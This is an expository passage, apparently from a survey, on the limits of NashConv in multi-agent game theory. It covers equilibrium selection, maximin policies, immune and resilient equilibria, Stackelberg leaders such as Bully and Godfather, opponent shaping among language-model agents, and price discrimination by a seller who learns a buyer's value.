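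Other researchers have steered the search towards equilibria with higher total payoffs, or higher welfare. Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, studied a bargaining game in which two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Their method builds up a collection of policies by repeatedly finding an equilibrium among the existing ones and training new policies to respond to it. Normally, each new policy maximises only its own payoff. Wang and Wellman added other goals to this objective, and the resulting equilibria had very different average payoffs:

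| Training objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Own payoff and the partner's payoff | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Own payoff and the product of both payoffs | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |
| Own payoff, with a penalty for inequality | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |

The two objectives with the highest totals still led to near-equilibria of the full game. Wang and Wellman searched for profitable deviations by training new policies and found gains of only around 0.01. Selfish players would therefore have almost no reason to abandon the original policies, even though those were trained with partly unselfish goals.

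In a related approach, Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025) built a policy that imitated high-welfare behaviour, then encouraged each newly trained policy to resemble it (*Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, their method tended to find better equilibria than the standard method without requiring more simulations.

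### How far selection can help

These results partly support the reply. When a game has both good and bad equilibria, researchers can often find a better one, but they do so with a criterion that isn't part of NashConv. NashConv can be near zero whether or not they apply that criterion, so the evidence that the outcome is good comes from the payoffs.

The criterion can also favour one player over another. Adding the partner's payoff to the training objective raised the total in the bargaining game from 9.21 to 12.68, but player 2's payoff fell from 4.95 to 3.44. When Wang and Wellman trained each player in a computer security game partly to reduce the other's payoff, the defender averaged −84.91 and the attacker 84.98 in the resulting equilibrium. When they instead encouraged each player to value the other's payoff, the defender averaged −13.43 and the attacker 53.43.

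Game theorists have proposed many rules for narrowing down a game's equilibria. Sorin lists perfect, proper, sequential, persistent, stable, divine and essential equilibria, among others. Many of these rules test whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes or rests on reasonable beliefs, and an equilibrium can pass such tests without being good for the players.

Even a method that picks a single equilibrium may pick a bad one. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Savani and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with completely random play and gradually reduces a bonus for randomness while keeping the deviation gains small. In almost all games, this leads to a unique equilibrium. In the assurance game where a lone defector gets 2.5, that equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting has the higher expected payoff against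 the random partner at the start.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar preference for safety in a much larger problem. Its authors followed a path of this kind in a game with 128 equilibria in random policies and reached the one they judged least risky. Selecting the least risky equilibrium is useful if players may fail to coordinate, but it does not guarantee high payoffs.

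Equilibrium selection cannot help in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, ran four standard learning algorithms on a version with all payoffs divided by five, and all four converged to mutual defection. The algorithms also reached the worse equilibrium in a stag hunt.

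Liu and colleagues then asked how high the total payoff could be for each limit on how much any one player could gain by deviating. They call the answer the exploitability-welfare frontier. In their version, a mediator can draw a pair of moves at random and tell each player which move to make.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the highest total is 2 if no player may have any incentive to deviate. If a mediator flipped a coin to decide which player defects and which cooperates, the total would rise to 5, an average of 2.5 each, and either player could gain only 0.5 by ignoring the mediator and always defecting. Reaching the full total of 6 requires mutual cooperation, where each player could gain 2 by defecting. Requiring a perfect score therefore lowers the total by 4 points, and tolerating a fairly small incentive to defect would recover 3 of them.

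When a game has several equilibria, finding the best one may be impractical. Liu and colleagues prove that even with a mediator, computing the highest total payoff at equilibrium is NP-hard in several common classes of large games, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Their algorithm is efficient when the pattern of interactions between players is simple enough. In other large games, researchers may be able to show that their equilibrium is better than the one a standard method found, but not that it is the best.

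## Partners who depart from the equilibrium

NashConv does not measure how one player's change of strategy affects the other, so a profile can score zero even if a partner could badly harm the agent by departing from it.

A change to the assurance game shows that NashConv ignores how much a partner's deviation hurts a player. In the original game, both players get 3 if they cooperate, and each does best by matching the other. If we subtract 100 from a player's payoff whenever its partner defects, the penalty applies whether the player itself cooperates or defects, so it cancels out of the player's gain from deviating. Every profile therefore keeps the same NashConv, which is still zero for mutual cooperation. But a partner who switches from cooperation to defection now lowers the cooperator's payoff by 103 instead of 3.

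Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe games that differ only in this way as strategically equivalent, because they have the same best responses and equilibria. These games also have the same NashConv at every profile, no matter how much more damage a partner can do in one than in another.

In the modified assurance game, the cooperator could have done little to protect itself. A defector would have incurred the same penalty, so the cooperator's worst-case loss is still only 1. In other games, the agent could have avoided the harm entirely by choosing a different policy.

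### Harm that costs the partner nothing

The Aumann-Maschler game, where equilibrium policies do not guarantee the equilibrium payoffs, shows how such harm arises:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Whatever pair of moves the players settle on, one of them wants to switch, so at equilibrium both must randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both moves have the same expected payoff. Let p be the probability of top and q the probability of left:

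Column player: left pays 1 − p and right pays p, so p = 1/2

Row player: top pays 2q and bottom pays 1 − q, so q = 1/3

The row player's probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs and are set to make the column player indifferent between left and right. The column player therefore gets 1/2 whichever it plays, but its choice changes the row player's payoff. The row player expects 2/3 at the equilibrium, but gets 1 against left and only 1/2 against right.

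The row player's safe policy instead chooses top a third of the time, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 2/3 whichever move the column player makes. The row player loses nothing by using this policy if the column player sticks to its equilibrium policy, because top and bottom then give the row player the same expected payoff.

The harm can be much larger relative to the stakes. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) describes a security game in which a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. At equilibrium, the defender guards the targets 31%, 47% and 22% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.96. If the attacker always chose the first target, it would earn no less, but the defender's expected payoff would fall to −3.06. The defender could have guaranteed itself an expected payoff of −0.96 against any attacker by guarding the targets 61%,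 1% and 37% of the time.

Mutual cooperation in the original assurance game has some protection against such departures, because a partner who switches to defection lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. This protects the cooperator only if the partner responds to that incentive. If the partner defects anyway, the cooperator's payoff falls from 3 to 0, which is below its security level of 1.

### Why a partner might depart

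Indifference alone can lead a player to depart from an equilibrium in random policies. In the Aumann-Maschler game, every policy is a best response for the column player when the row player follows its equilibrium policy. The column player would therefore earn as much by always choosing right as by choosing left a third of the time, as the equilibrium requires. Sorin concludes that something like a unique best response is necessary to enforce equilibrium play.

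A partner may also have different payoffs from the ones in the model. Suppose the column player really gets 1.1 instead of 1 when the moves are top and right. Against a row player who mixes equally, choosing right gives the column player 0.55 on average, and choosing left gives 0.5. The column player will therefore always choose right, and the row player will lose the full 1/6, although the model was wrong by only 0.1 in one cell. Ganzfried gives the example of an attacker who values a successful attack differently from the defender's estimate. Such an attacker may look irrational to the defender while acting sensibly given its own payoffs.

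Unexpected motives can help other players as well as harm them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example of a helpful one from the file-sharing network Gnutella. Sharing files used bandwidth and risked a lawsuit, while a user's own downloads depended only on what others shared. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, as these payoffs would suggest. But the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because they enjoyed providing everyone else with music.

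Partners may also depart by mistake, even when doing so lowers their own payoff. A computer may fail, or a player may misunderstand the rules. One error can have lasting consequences if an equilibrium relies on threats. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate under the threat of permanent defection. With payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, as before, steady cooperation is worth 30 to each player. If the partner defects once by accident, the agent gets 0 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. Always defecting would have guaranteed it 10. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) makes a similar point about computer networks, where the punishment for one faulty device can block the protocol for everyone.

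Finally, a partner may want to do harm. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined the amount a player can secure by imagining an opponent "guided by the desire to inflict a loss". How much spite it takes to change a partner's play depends on the game. In the assurance game, a partner will defect on a cooperator only if it values each point the cooperator loses at more than a third of a point of its own payoff. In the Aumann-Maschler game, any spite makes the column player always choose right.

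### Maximin or equilibrium?

These dangers raise the question of whether players should use their equilibrium policies at all. The economist John Harsanyi studied a class of games he called "unprofitable", in which maximin policies guarantee both players their equilibrium payoffs but do not themselves form an equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven discuss one of his examples:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
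| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player chooses x 80% of the time, the column player chooses x half the time, and their payoffs are 1.5 and 1.6. If the column player always chooses y instead, it still gets 1.6, but the row player gets only 0.4. The row player could have guaranteed 1.5 by choosing x a quarter of the time. Harsanyi argued that rational players should use maximin in such games. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, but thought maximin seemed preferable, according to *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014).

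Such games are common. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2011) considered two-player games with two actions each, no dominated actions, and no ties between a player's own actions. He proved that if a player's maximin policy randomizes between the two actions, it guarantees the player exactly its payoff at an equilibrium.

In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two players send messages over a fast line and a slow line. Suppose the fast line is worth 15 to a player who has it alone and the slow line 12, and sharing a line halves its value. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each uses the fast line two thirds of the time and expects 10. If the partner instead always uses the fast line, the partner still expects 10, but the agent expects only 9. The agent can guarantee itself an expected 10, whatever the partner does, by using the fast line four ninths of the time. In a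 version with many players, Tennenholtz found a policy that guarantees 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff, so even where safety means giving up some payoff, the loss can be small.

Experiments suggest that people do depart from equilibrium in unprofitable games, but not necessarily in favour of maximin. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) found that neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in two such games. *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* reports an experiment in which people could choose the probabilities of their actions directly, and their choices again differed greatly from both predictions. A model in which players make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more, predicted the average choices well. An agent that meets people in such games is therefore likely to face departures from equilibrium,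 though not necessarily the worst one.

#### The case against maximin

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores what the partner wants. In the assurance game, the maximin policy is to defect, and two players who follow it get 1 each instead of 3. Ismail constructs a more extreme case from an unprofitable game in which the players get 3 and 4 in equilibrium, the same amounts that maximin guarantees. He then gives each player an extra action called "trick". A player who chooses it gets 0, and a partner who chose one of the original actions loses a tiny amount.

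The original equilibrium remains an equilibrium, because neither player would give up 3 or 4 to get 0. But every original action now risks a tiny loss, while *trick* guarantees 0, so the maximin policy is *trick*. Both players would then get 0 to avoid a loss that the partner could cause only by giving up its own payoff.

Ismail's remedy is to judge an agreement by the worst that could happen if the partner departs only when it strictly gains. This makes trick irrelevant, but it also rules out the departures that made maximin attractive. In the Aumann-Maschler game, the column player gains nothing by always choosing right, so the equilibrium counts as perfectly safe for the row player by this standard.

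Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, raise a different objection. They propose that if a theory advising both players recommends the same pair of policies in two games, it should still recommend that pair when a coin toss decides which game is played. Suppose the second game is the Aumann-Maschler game with left and right swapped. In both games, maximin tells the row player to choose top a third of the time and the column player to mix equally. But if the players choose before the coin toss, top pays the row player 1 on average and bottom pays 1/2, whatever the column player does. The row player should therefore always choose top, whereas the proposed rule would have maximin still recommend it only a third of the time.

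The equilibrium policies do not break the rule. The column player's policy changes when the columns swap, so the two games do not share a pair of recommendations. This is a good reason for a theorist not to recommend maximin to both players as a general principle, but it is much less reassuring to someone whose agent will meet a partner that has not followed the theorist's advice.

#### When maximin does better

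Maximin can also give players more than equilibrium play, not just the same amount more safely. Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, presents this game:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time, and y and z a quarter of the time each. The maximin policy never uses x and chooses y five eighths of the time.

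| Both players use | Payoff each | Guaranteed payoff | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 5.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Maximin policy | 6.125 | 5.5 | 3 |

The economist Karl Schlag objected that a maximin payoff cannot be higher than an equilibrium payoff. Seven replied that this is true of the guarantee, 5.5, but not of what two maximin players receive. They do better than their guarantees because neither is trying to hurt the other.

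NashConv is 3 at the maximin profile because each player could gain 1.5 by always choosing y. But if one player did this, the other's payoff would also rise, from 6.125 to 6.5. At the equilibrium, a partner could switch to always choosing z without lowering its own payoff and cut the agent's payoff from 5.75 to 2.5. A researcher who ranked the two profiles by NashConv would therefore prefer the equilibrium, even though its payoffs are lower and a partner's deviation can do more harm there.

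Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games like this example, in which both players do better with maximin than at any equilibrium, exist whenever each player has at least two actions and one has at least three, but not when both have only two. Many of these games keep this property after small changes to the payoffs. The opposite ranking, in which an equilibrium beats maximin for both players, is equally robust to such changes and needs only two actions each. The result refutes the claim that equilibrium play always gives higher payoffs, but it does not show that maximin is generally better.

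Ganzfried proposes a compromise, the "safe equilibrium", which assumes that the partner minimizes the agent's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In the assurance game, if an otherwise cooperative partner defects with probability ε, the agent's expected payoff is 3 − 3ε from cooperating and 2 − ε from defecting, so cooperating is better when ε is below a half. In the security game, the defender should use its equilibrium policy if ε is below about 31%, its maximin policy if ε is above about 57%, and a third policy in between.

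This seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute for a particular agent. A safe equilibrium always exists, although finding one is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. However, the answer depends on ε, and choosing ε requires knowledge of the likely partners.

### Tolerating faulty partners and coalitions

Other researchers have built protection against departures into the definition of equilibrium. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) explains that secure equilibrium assumes each player first maximises its own payoff and then minimises the other's. Such a player prefers payoffs of 4 for itself and 3 for its partner to payoffs of 4 each. The equilibrium of the Aumann-Maschler game is not secure, because the column player could switch to right, keep its 1/2 and leave the row player worse off. Mutual cooperation in the assurance game is secure, because a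 partner who defected would lower its own payoff by 1. Secure equilibrium therefore rules out harm that leaves the harming player's own payoff intact, but it does not protect against errors or against partners willing to accept a lower payoff to do harm.

Immunity does protect against them. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced it in 2006, drawing on the study of computer networks in which some machines fail or act maliciously. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give a formal definition. Without the private information that their version also covers, a profile π is t-immune if

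uᵢ(π′_T, π₋_T) ≥ uᵢ(π)

for every group T of at most t players, every set of policies π′_T that the group could adopt, and every player i outside the group. In words, nothing that up to t players do can lower the payoff of anyone else.

Halpern illustrates the idea with a bargaining table. If everyone stays, everyone gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium with the highest possible payoffs, and no group can gain by leaving. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. With two players, this equilibrium is much like mutual cooperation in the assurance game.

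| Equilibrium | NashConv | Secure | 1-immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Maschler game | 0 | No | No |
| Assurance game, both cooperate | 0 | Yes | No |
| Assurance game, both defect | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Mutual defection passes both tests because a partner who departs from it loses 1 and raises the other player's payoff from 1 to 2. It is still the worse equilibrium for both players. In a two-player game, 1-immunity means that each player's policy guarantees its equilibrium payoff. A player's security level is the most that any of its policies can guarantee, so a 1-immune equilibrium cannot give either player more than that. If cooperation gives a player more than its security level, some departure by the partner would lower that player's payoff.

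Unlike immunity, which concerns harm to players who stay with the profile, resilience concerns gains to groups that leave it. A profile is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can all gain by leaving it together. In the Offense-Defense game, the equilibrium in which the two attackers fight each other is not 2-resilient, because both would gain by attacking player 0 together.

Abraham and colleagues trace this idea to Aumann's work in 1959 and compare several variants. Their stronger version rules out any group departure that benefits even one member, since one player might control the others by hijacking their machines or paying them. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston's coalition-proof equilibrium is more lenient because it ignores a group's departure if some members would then want to break away from the new arrangement.

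A profile's resilience can also depend on whether the group's members can talk. In one of Abraham and colleagues' examples, a player gets 1 for passing, 5 for correctly guessing another player's private bit, and −5 for guessing wrongly. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the player passes. If the other player can reveal the bit, guessing is worth 5.

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and no group of up to k players can profit by departing together, even with the help of up to t others. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1 and t is 0, so a NashConv of zero certifies protection against one self-interested player and no faulty ones. Halpern notes that equilibria with higher k or t do not exist in every game, but may become possible if a trusted mediator can coordinate the players. With enough players, they can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. If they do not rely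 on cryptography, threats of punishment or knowledge of each other's payoffs, this requires more than 3k + 3t players in general. For example, tolerating one self-interested player and one faulty one requires at least seven.

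## Partners who commit first

A partner can leave an agent with a poor payoff without departing from equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria and the partner commits to its policy first, an agent that best-responds may end up in the equilibrium its partner prefers, where NashConv is zero.

### The chicken game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each decides whether to yield by swerving or to hold out by driving straight on. Littman and Stone use these payoffs:

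| | Partner yields | Partner holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Hold out** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. The two outcomes in which only one player yields are therefore equilibria, and NashConv is zero at both. If both yield or both hold out, each player could gain 0.5 by switching, so NashConv is 1. In a third equilibrium, each player yields with probability 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 2.25.

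An agent that always settles on a best response to its partner's behaviour will learn to hold out if the partner always yields, and gets 3.5. If the partner always holds out, the agent learns to yield and gets 1.5. In both cases, the agent has no deviation gain once play settles, because it is playing a best response. But a partner who expects the agent to adapt can hold out until it yields, which leaves the agent with 1.5.

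The deviation gain doesn't reflect this because it only compares the 1.5 the agent gets by yielding with the 1 it would get by holding out against the same partner. If the partner was also willing to adapt, the agent might have got 3.5 by holding out longer.

### Leader, follower and Stackelberg value

A leader is a player who fixes its policy first, and a follower is one who observes that policy and best-responds. The leader's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most it can obtain this way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it as

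max over π₁ of max over π₂ in BR(π₁) of u₁(π₁, π₂)

where BR(π₁) is the set of the follower's best responses to π₁. The inner maximum assumes that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best.

In chicken, the follower yields if the leader holds out with probability h of at least one half. The leader's expected payoff is then 3 + 0.5h, which is highest when the leader always holds out (h = 1), so its Stackelberg value is 3.5.

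The best commitment need not be part of an equilibrium. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the row player 1 more than down, so the only equilibrium is up and left. If the row player can commit to down, however, the column player will choose right and the row player will get 2. If the row player instead commits to a coin toss between up and down, the column player is indifferent, and if it chooses right, the row player averages 2.5.

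| Profile | Payoffs | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Down, right | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss, right | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since the follower is best-responding, NashConv here is the amount the leader could gain by going back on its commitment. The commitment to down has the highest NashConv, although it makes the leader better off than at equilibrium and leaves the follower no worse off. In chicken, by contrast, the leader has no reason to go back on its commitment once the follower yields, so NashConv is zero even though the follower does badly.

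A leader that can commit to a randomised policy never does worse than at equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Conitzer argues that the leader could always commit to its own equilibrium policy. The follower's equilibrium policy would still be a best response, so the leader would get at least its equilibrium payoff. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove a version of this result that also covers less favourable tie-breaking. In two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value equals the security level.

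### Bully

Littman and Stone tested a simple leader called Bully. For each of its actions, Bully works out how a follower would respond, then picks the action that pays best after that response:

i* = argmax over i of M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmax over j of M₂(i, j)

Here M₁ contains Bully's payoffs and M₂ the follower's. In chicken, Bully always holds out, because the follower then yields and Bully gets 3.5, whereas if Bully yielded, the follower would hold out and Bully would get 1.5. The rule considers only fixed actions, so in Conitzer's game Bully would commit to down and get 2, even though committing to a coin toss would give it 2.5.

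Littman and Stone paired Bully with two kinds of Q-learner. One had no memory and kept a single estimate of each action's value, while the other kept separate estimates depending on its own previous action. Both learners chose a random action a tenth of the time. Littman and Stone ran each pairing 100 times, for 30,000 rounds each time, and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds.

The table shows the average payoff per round of the player named on the left. It includes Godfather, a second leader that uses threats.

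| | Chicken, memoryless partner | Chicken, partner with memory | Prisoner's dilemma, memoryless partner | Prisoner's dilemma, partner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless learner** | 2.452 | 2.391 | 1.179 | 1.169 |
| **Learner with memory** | 2.535 | 2.868 | 1.156 | 1.204 |
| **Bully** | 3.375 | 3.374 | 1.202 | 1.198 |
| **Godfather** | 2.849 | 2.948 | 1.383 | 2.947 |

In chicken, Bully averaged 3.375, which is what it would get if its partner yielded except when a random move made the partner hold out. The partner would then average 1.475. Two memoryless learners averaged 2.452 each, with a standard deviation of 0.703 because chance decided which of them yielded. Meeting Bully instead of another learner therefore lowered a memoryless learner's average payoff by about 1 per round. Without the random moves, NashConv would be zero whether the player holding out was Bully or one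 of two learners.

Two learners with memory did better than that, averaging 2.868 each. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that both usually yielded, so most of their payoff came from an outcome with a NashConv of 1. In their account, one learner tried holding out every few dozen rounds, which paid off until the partner adapted, and then both went back to yielding.

Language models can lead each other too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, on several repeated games. Opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how its partner learns. The ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, using its total payoff across them, so training rewarded it for changing the learner's behaviour in ways that raised the shaper's own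 payoff.

In one version of chicken, two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each, because every run ended with one of them yielding to the other. A shaper averaged 2.98 and its partner 1.01. The total hardly changed, but the shaper got the larger share every time. Both kinds of training ended close to an equilibrium, so NashConv would not reveal the difference.

### Godfather

Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and continues for as long as the partner plays the other half. Whenever the partner plays anything else, Godfather punishes it in the next round by holding it to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma, this amounts to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In chicken, Godfather yields at first but refuses to yield in the round after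 the partner holds out, even though this can lower its own payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather averaged 2.947 against the learner with memory, close to the 3 from mutual cooperation. The learner discounted payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per round, so steady cooperation is worth 30. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth only 29.3, because the learner gains an extra 2 in the first round but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next, when Godfather defects.

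The memoryless learner could not connect the punishment with its move in the previous round, so Godfather averaged only 1.383 against it. In chicken, Godfather did well against both learners. Littman and Stone were surprised that Godfather worked against the memoryless one, and suggest that the learner kept forgetting and relearning that holding out was a bad idea.

NashConv can rank Bully above Godfather. Suppose a learner with memory has settled on always yielding to Godfather in chicken. The learner's choices depend only on its own past moves, so it would keep yielding even if Godfather stopped yielding. Godfather could therefore get 3.5 per round instead of 3, which makes the pair's NashConv 0.5 per round. Bully already gets 3.5 against a yielding learner, so that pair's NashConv is zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, NashConv is 2 per round for Godfather's pair and zero for Bully's, although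 Godfather and its partner each earn about three times as much as two defectors.

### How much a leader can take

A leader can reduce a best-responding follower's payoff to the follower's security level, but no lower, because the follower can always play its maximin policy. In chicken, a player can guarantee itself 1.5 by yielding, and Bully's partner gets the same amount. In Conitzer's game, the coin toss gives the follower its security level of 0.5, half of what it gets at equilibrium.

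This limit protects a follower only if it best-responds. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper exploited the way its partner learned, and the partner earned only 0.10 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it 1.

A leader can often earn more in a repeated game because it can commit to a plan for the whole game, including threats. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, Bully can do no better than mutual defection. But a leader that threatens permanent defection can make the follower cooperate in every round while itself cooperating in just over a third of them. The leader then averages nearly 4.33 per round, close to the limit set by the folk theorem.

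Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, show how to construct such plans when the number of rounds is fixed. Their leader puts the follower's worst rounds first and its best rounds last, because a follower that got the good rounds first could then abandon the plan. The plan requires commitment because the leader would gain by breaking its promise in those last rounds. Collina and colleagues prove that in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader can earn strictly more than it would from mutual defection.

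The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs. Bully's rule uses them, but a real partner may have to discover them through play. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that learning to lead is impossible if the leader assumes only that the follower is a no-regret learner, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as the best single action in hindsight.

Commitment can also help both players, so an agent that is easy to lead does well when its interests match the leader's. In the assurance game, Bully chooses to cooperate because a follower will then cooperate too. Bully averaged 2.850, compared with 1.431 for a pair of memoryless learners. Its partner would have averaged about 2.95, because each random defection by the partner cut the partner's payoff from 3 to 2 but Bully's from 3 to 0. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same effect in a stag hunt. Two ordinary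 learners averaged 1.30 each, and 90% of their runs ended in the worse equilibrium, while a shaper and its partner each averaged 3.96.

### When both players lead

Two Bullies in chicken both hold out and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 either could have guaranteed by yielding. In their slides on the experiments, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, Stone and Littman note that Bully "loses to self" in this game while Godfather does not. Two Godfathers would both yield and get 3 each.

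A frozen agent that always holds out cannot be led, and no partner can get more than 1.5 from it. A holdout gets 3.5 against a learner and 1 against another holdout, while a learner gets about 2.5 and 1.5 against the same partners. Holding out therefore gives a higher average payoff if more than about a third of partners are learners. This gives developers an incentive to build agents that don't adapt when they expect most other agents to do so.

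The collision between two Bullies does show up in NashConv, because the pair has a score of 1. But either Bully paired with a partner that had learned to yield would have had a score of zero, so a developer who tested only with the yielding partner would have seen no problem.

In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that modern training methods share this weakness. They show that several opponent-shaping algorithms approximate Stackelberg strategies, in which each agent assumes that the other will best-respond. When both agents assume this in chicken, both drive straight, which they call the "Chicken Catastrophe".

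They address this by letting an agent pursue a different goal while still assuming that its partner will best-respond. For example, the agent can maximise the payoff of whichever player is worse off. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, both players then hold out half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2.25.

Levi and colleagues also developed an algorithm that learns from experience which goal serves the agent best. When it played a copy of itself, it chose egalitarian and fair goals, and the two leaders avoided the catastrophe. Against an ordinary learner, it went back to maximising its own payoff, which left the follower no better off.

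### Credible and visible commitments

A commitment works only if the follower believes it. In Conitzer's game, the row player cannot get 2 just by announcing that it will play down, because it would gain 1 by playing up whatever the column player did. The column player would expect this and choose left. An announcement is more likely to work in chicken, because if the partner believes that a player will hold out, holding out is that player's best move. But the partner can make the same announcement.

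Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept the offer or lose the sale. Negotiators can achieve something similar by staking their reputations or by sending an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time.

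Such commitments can fail. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. If each side mails its commitment before receiving the other's, they are stuck with incompatible demands, much like two Bullies.

Garrido-Merchán likens credible commitment in a trained agent to frozen weights, meaning that the numbers that determine the neural network's behaviour no longer change. Such an agent cannot learn to back down, but its developer may still be able to retrain or replace it. The commitment is therefore only as firm as the developer's commitment to leave the agent unchanged.

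Garrido-Merchán also points out that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not really a leader. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. In Conitzer's game, for example, a follower who is certain that the leader chose down will dismiss any sign of up as noise and choose right. The leader can then switch to up and get 3. A follower who anticipates this will choose left, which returns the players to the original equilibrium.

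van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring random policies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium in random policies that is close to the Stackelberg outcome. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, an experiment with a similar game, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

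*The Fragility of Commitment* identifies a related problem. In many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were hidden. Commitment regains its value in models where players are not fully rational, so the theoretical objections seem weaker for imperfect learners than for ideal players.

In Littman and Stone's experiments, the learners had no access to Bully's policy. They learned through repeated play that yielding gave a payoff of 1.5 and holding out gave 1. In a single meeting, a new partner would have no time to learn to yield to Bully.

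A follower may be able to protect itself by seeming unable to respond. Littman and Stone suggest that a follower could sometimes benefit from convincing a leader that the follower understands the effects of its own actions too poorly to be worth threatening. Schelling similarly observed that a threat cannot deter an adversary who cannot understand it. This defence has little value against Bully, which makes no threats that depend on its partner's moves, and the memoryless learner learned to yield even though it could not understand a threat.

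## Partners who know more

NashConv is computed for a particular game, which specifies what each player knows when it moves. A partner who knows more, perhaps about the agent's goals or how it learns, is playing a different game, so the original score does not apply.

### A seller who learns the buyer's value

Suppose a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The seller has no costs and names one price, and the buyer accepts any price below its value. If the seller does not know the value, a price of p leads to a sale with probability 1 − p/10, so the seller's expected revenue is

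p × (1 − p/10)

The seller's average revenue is highest at a price of 5, where it is 2.5. The buyer then buys half the time. When it does, its value exceeds the price by 2.5 on average, so its expected surplus is 1.25.

A seller who has learned the value, perhaps from the buyer's browsing history, will charge just under it.

| Seller | Price | Seller's revenue | Buyer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
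| Does not know the value | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Knows the value | Just under the value | Almost 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 5 |

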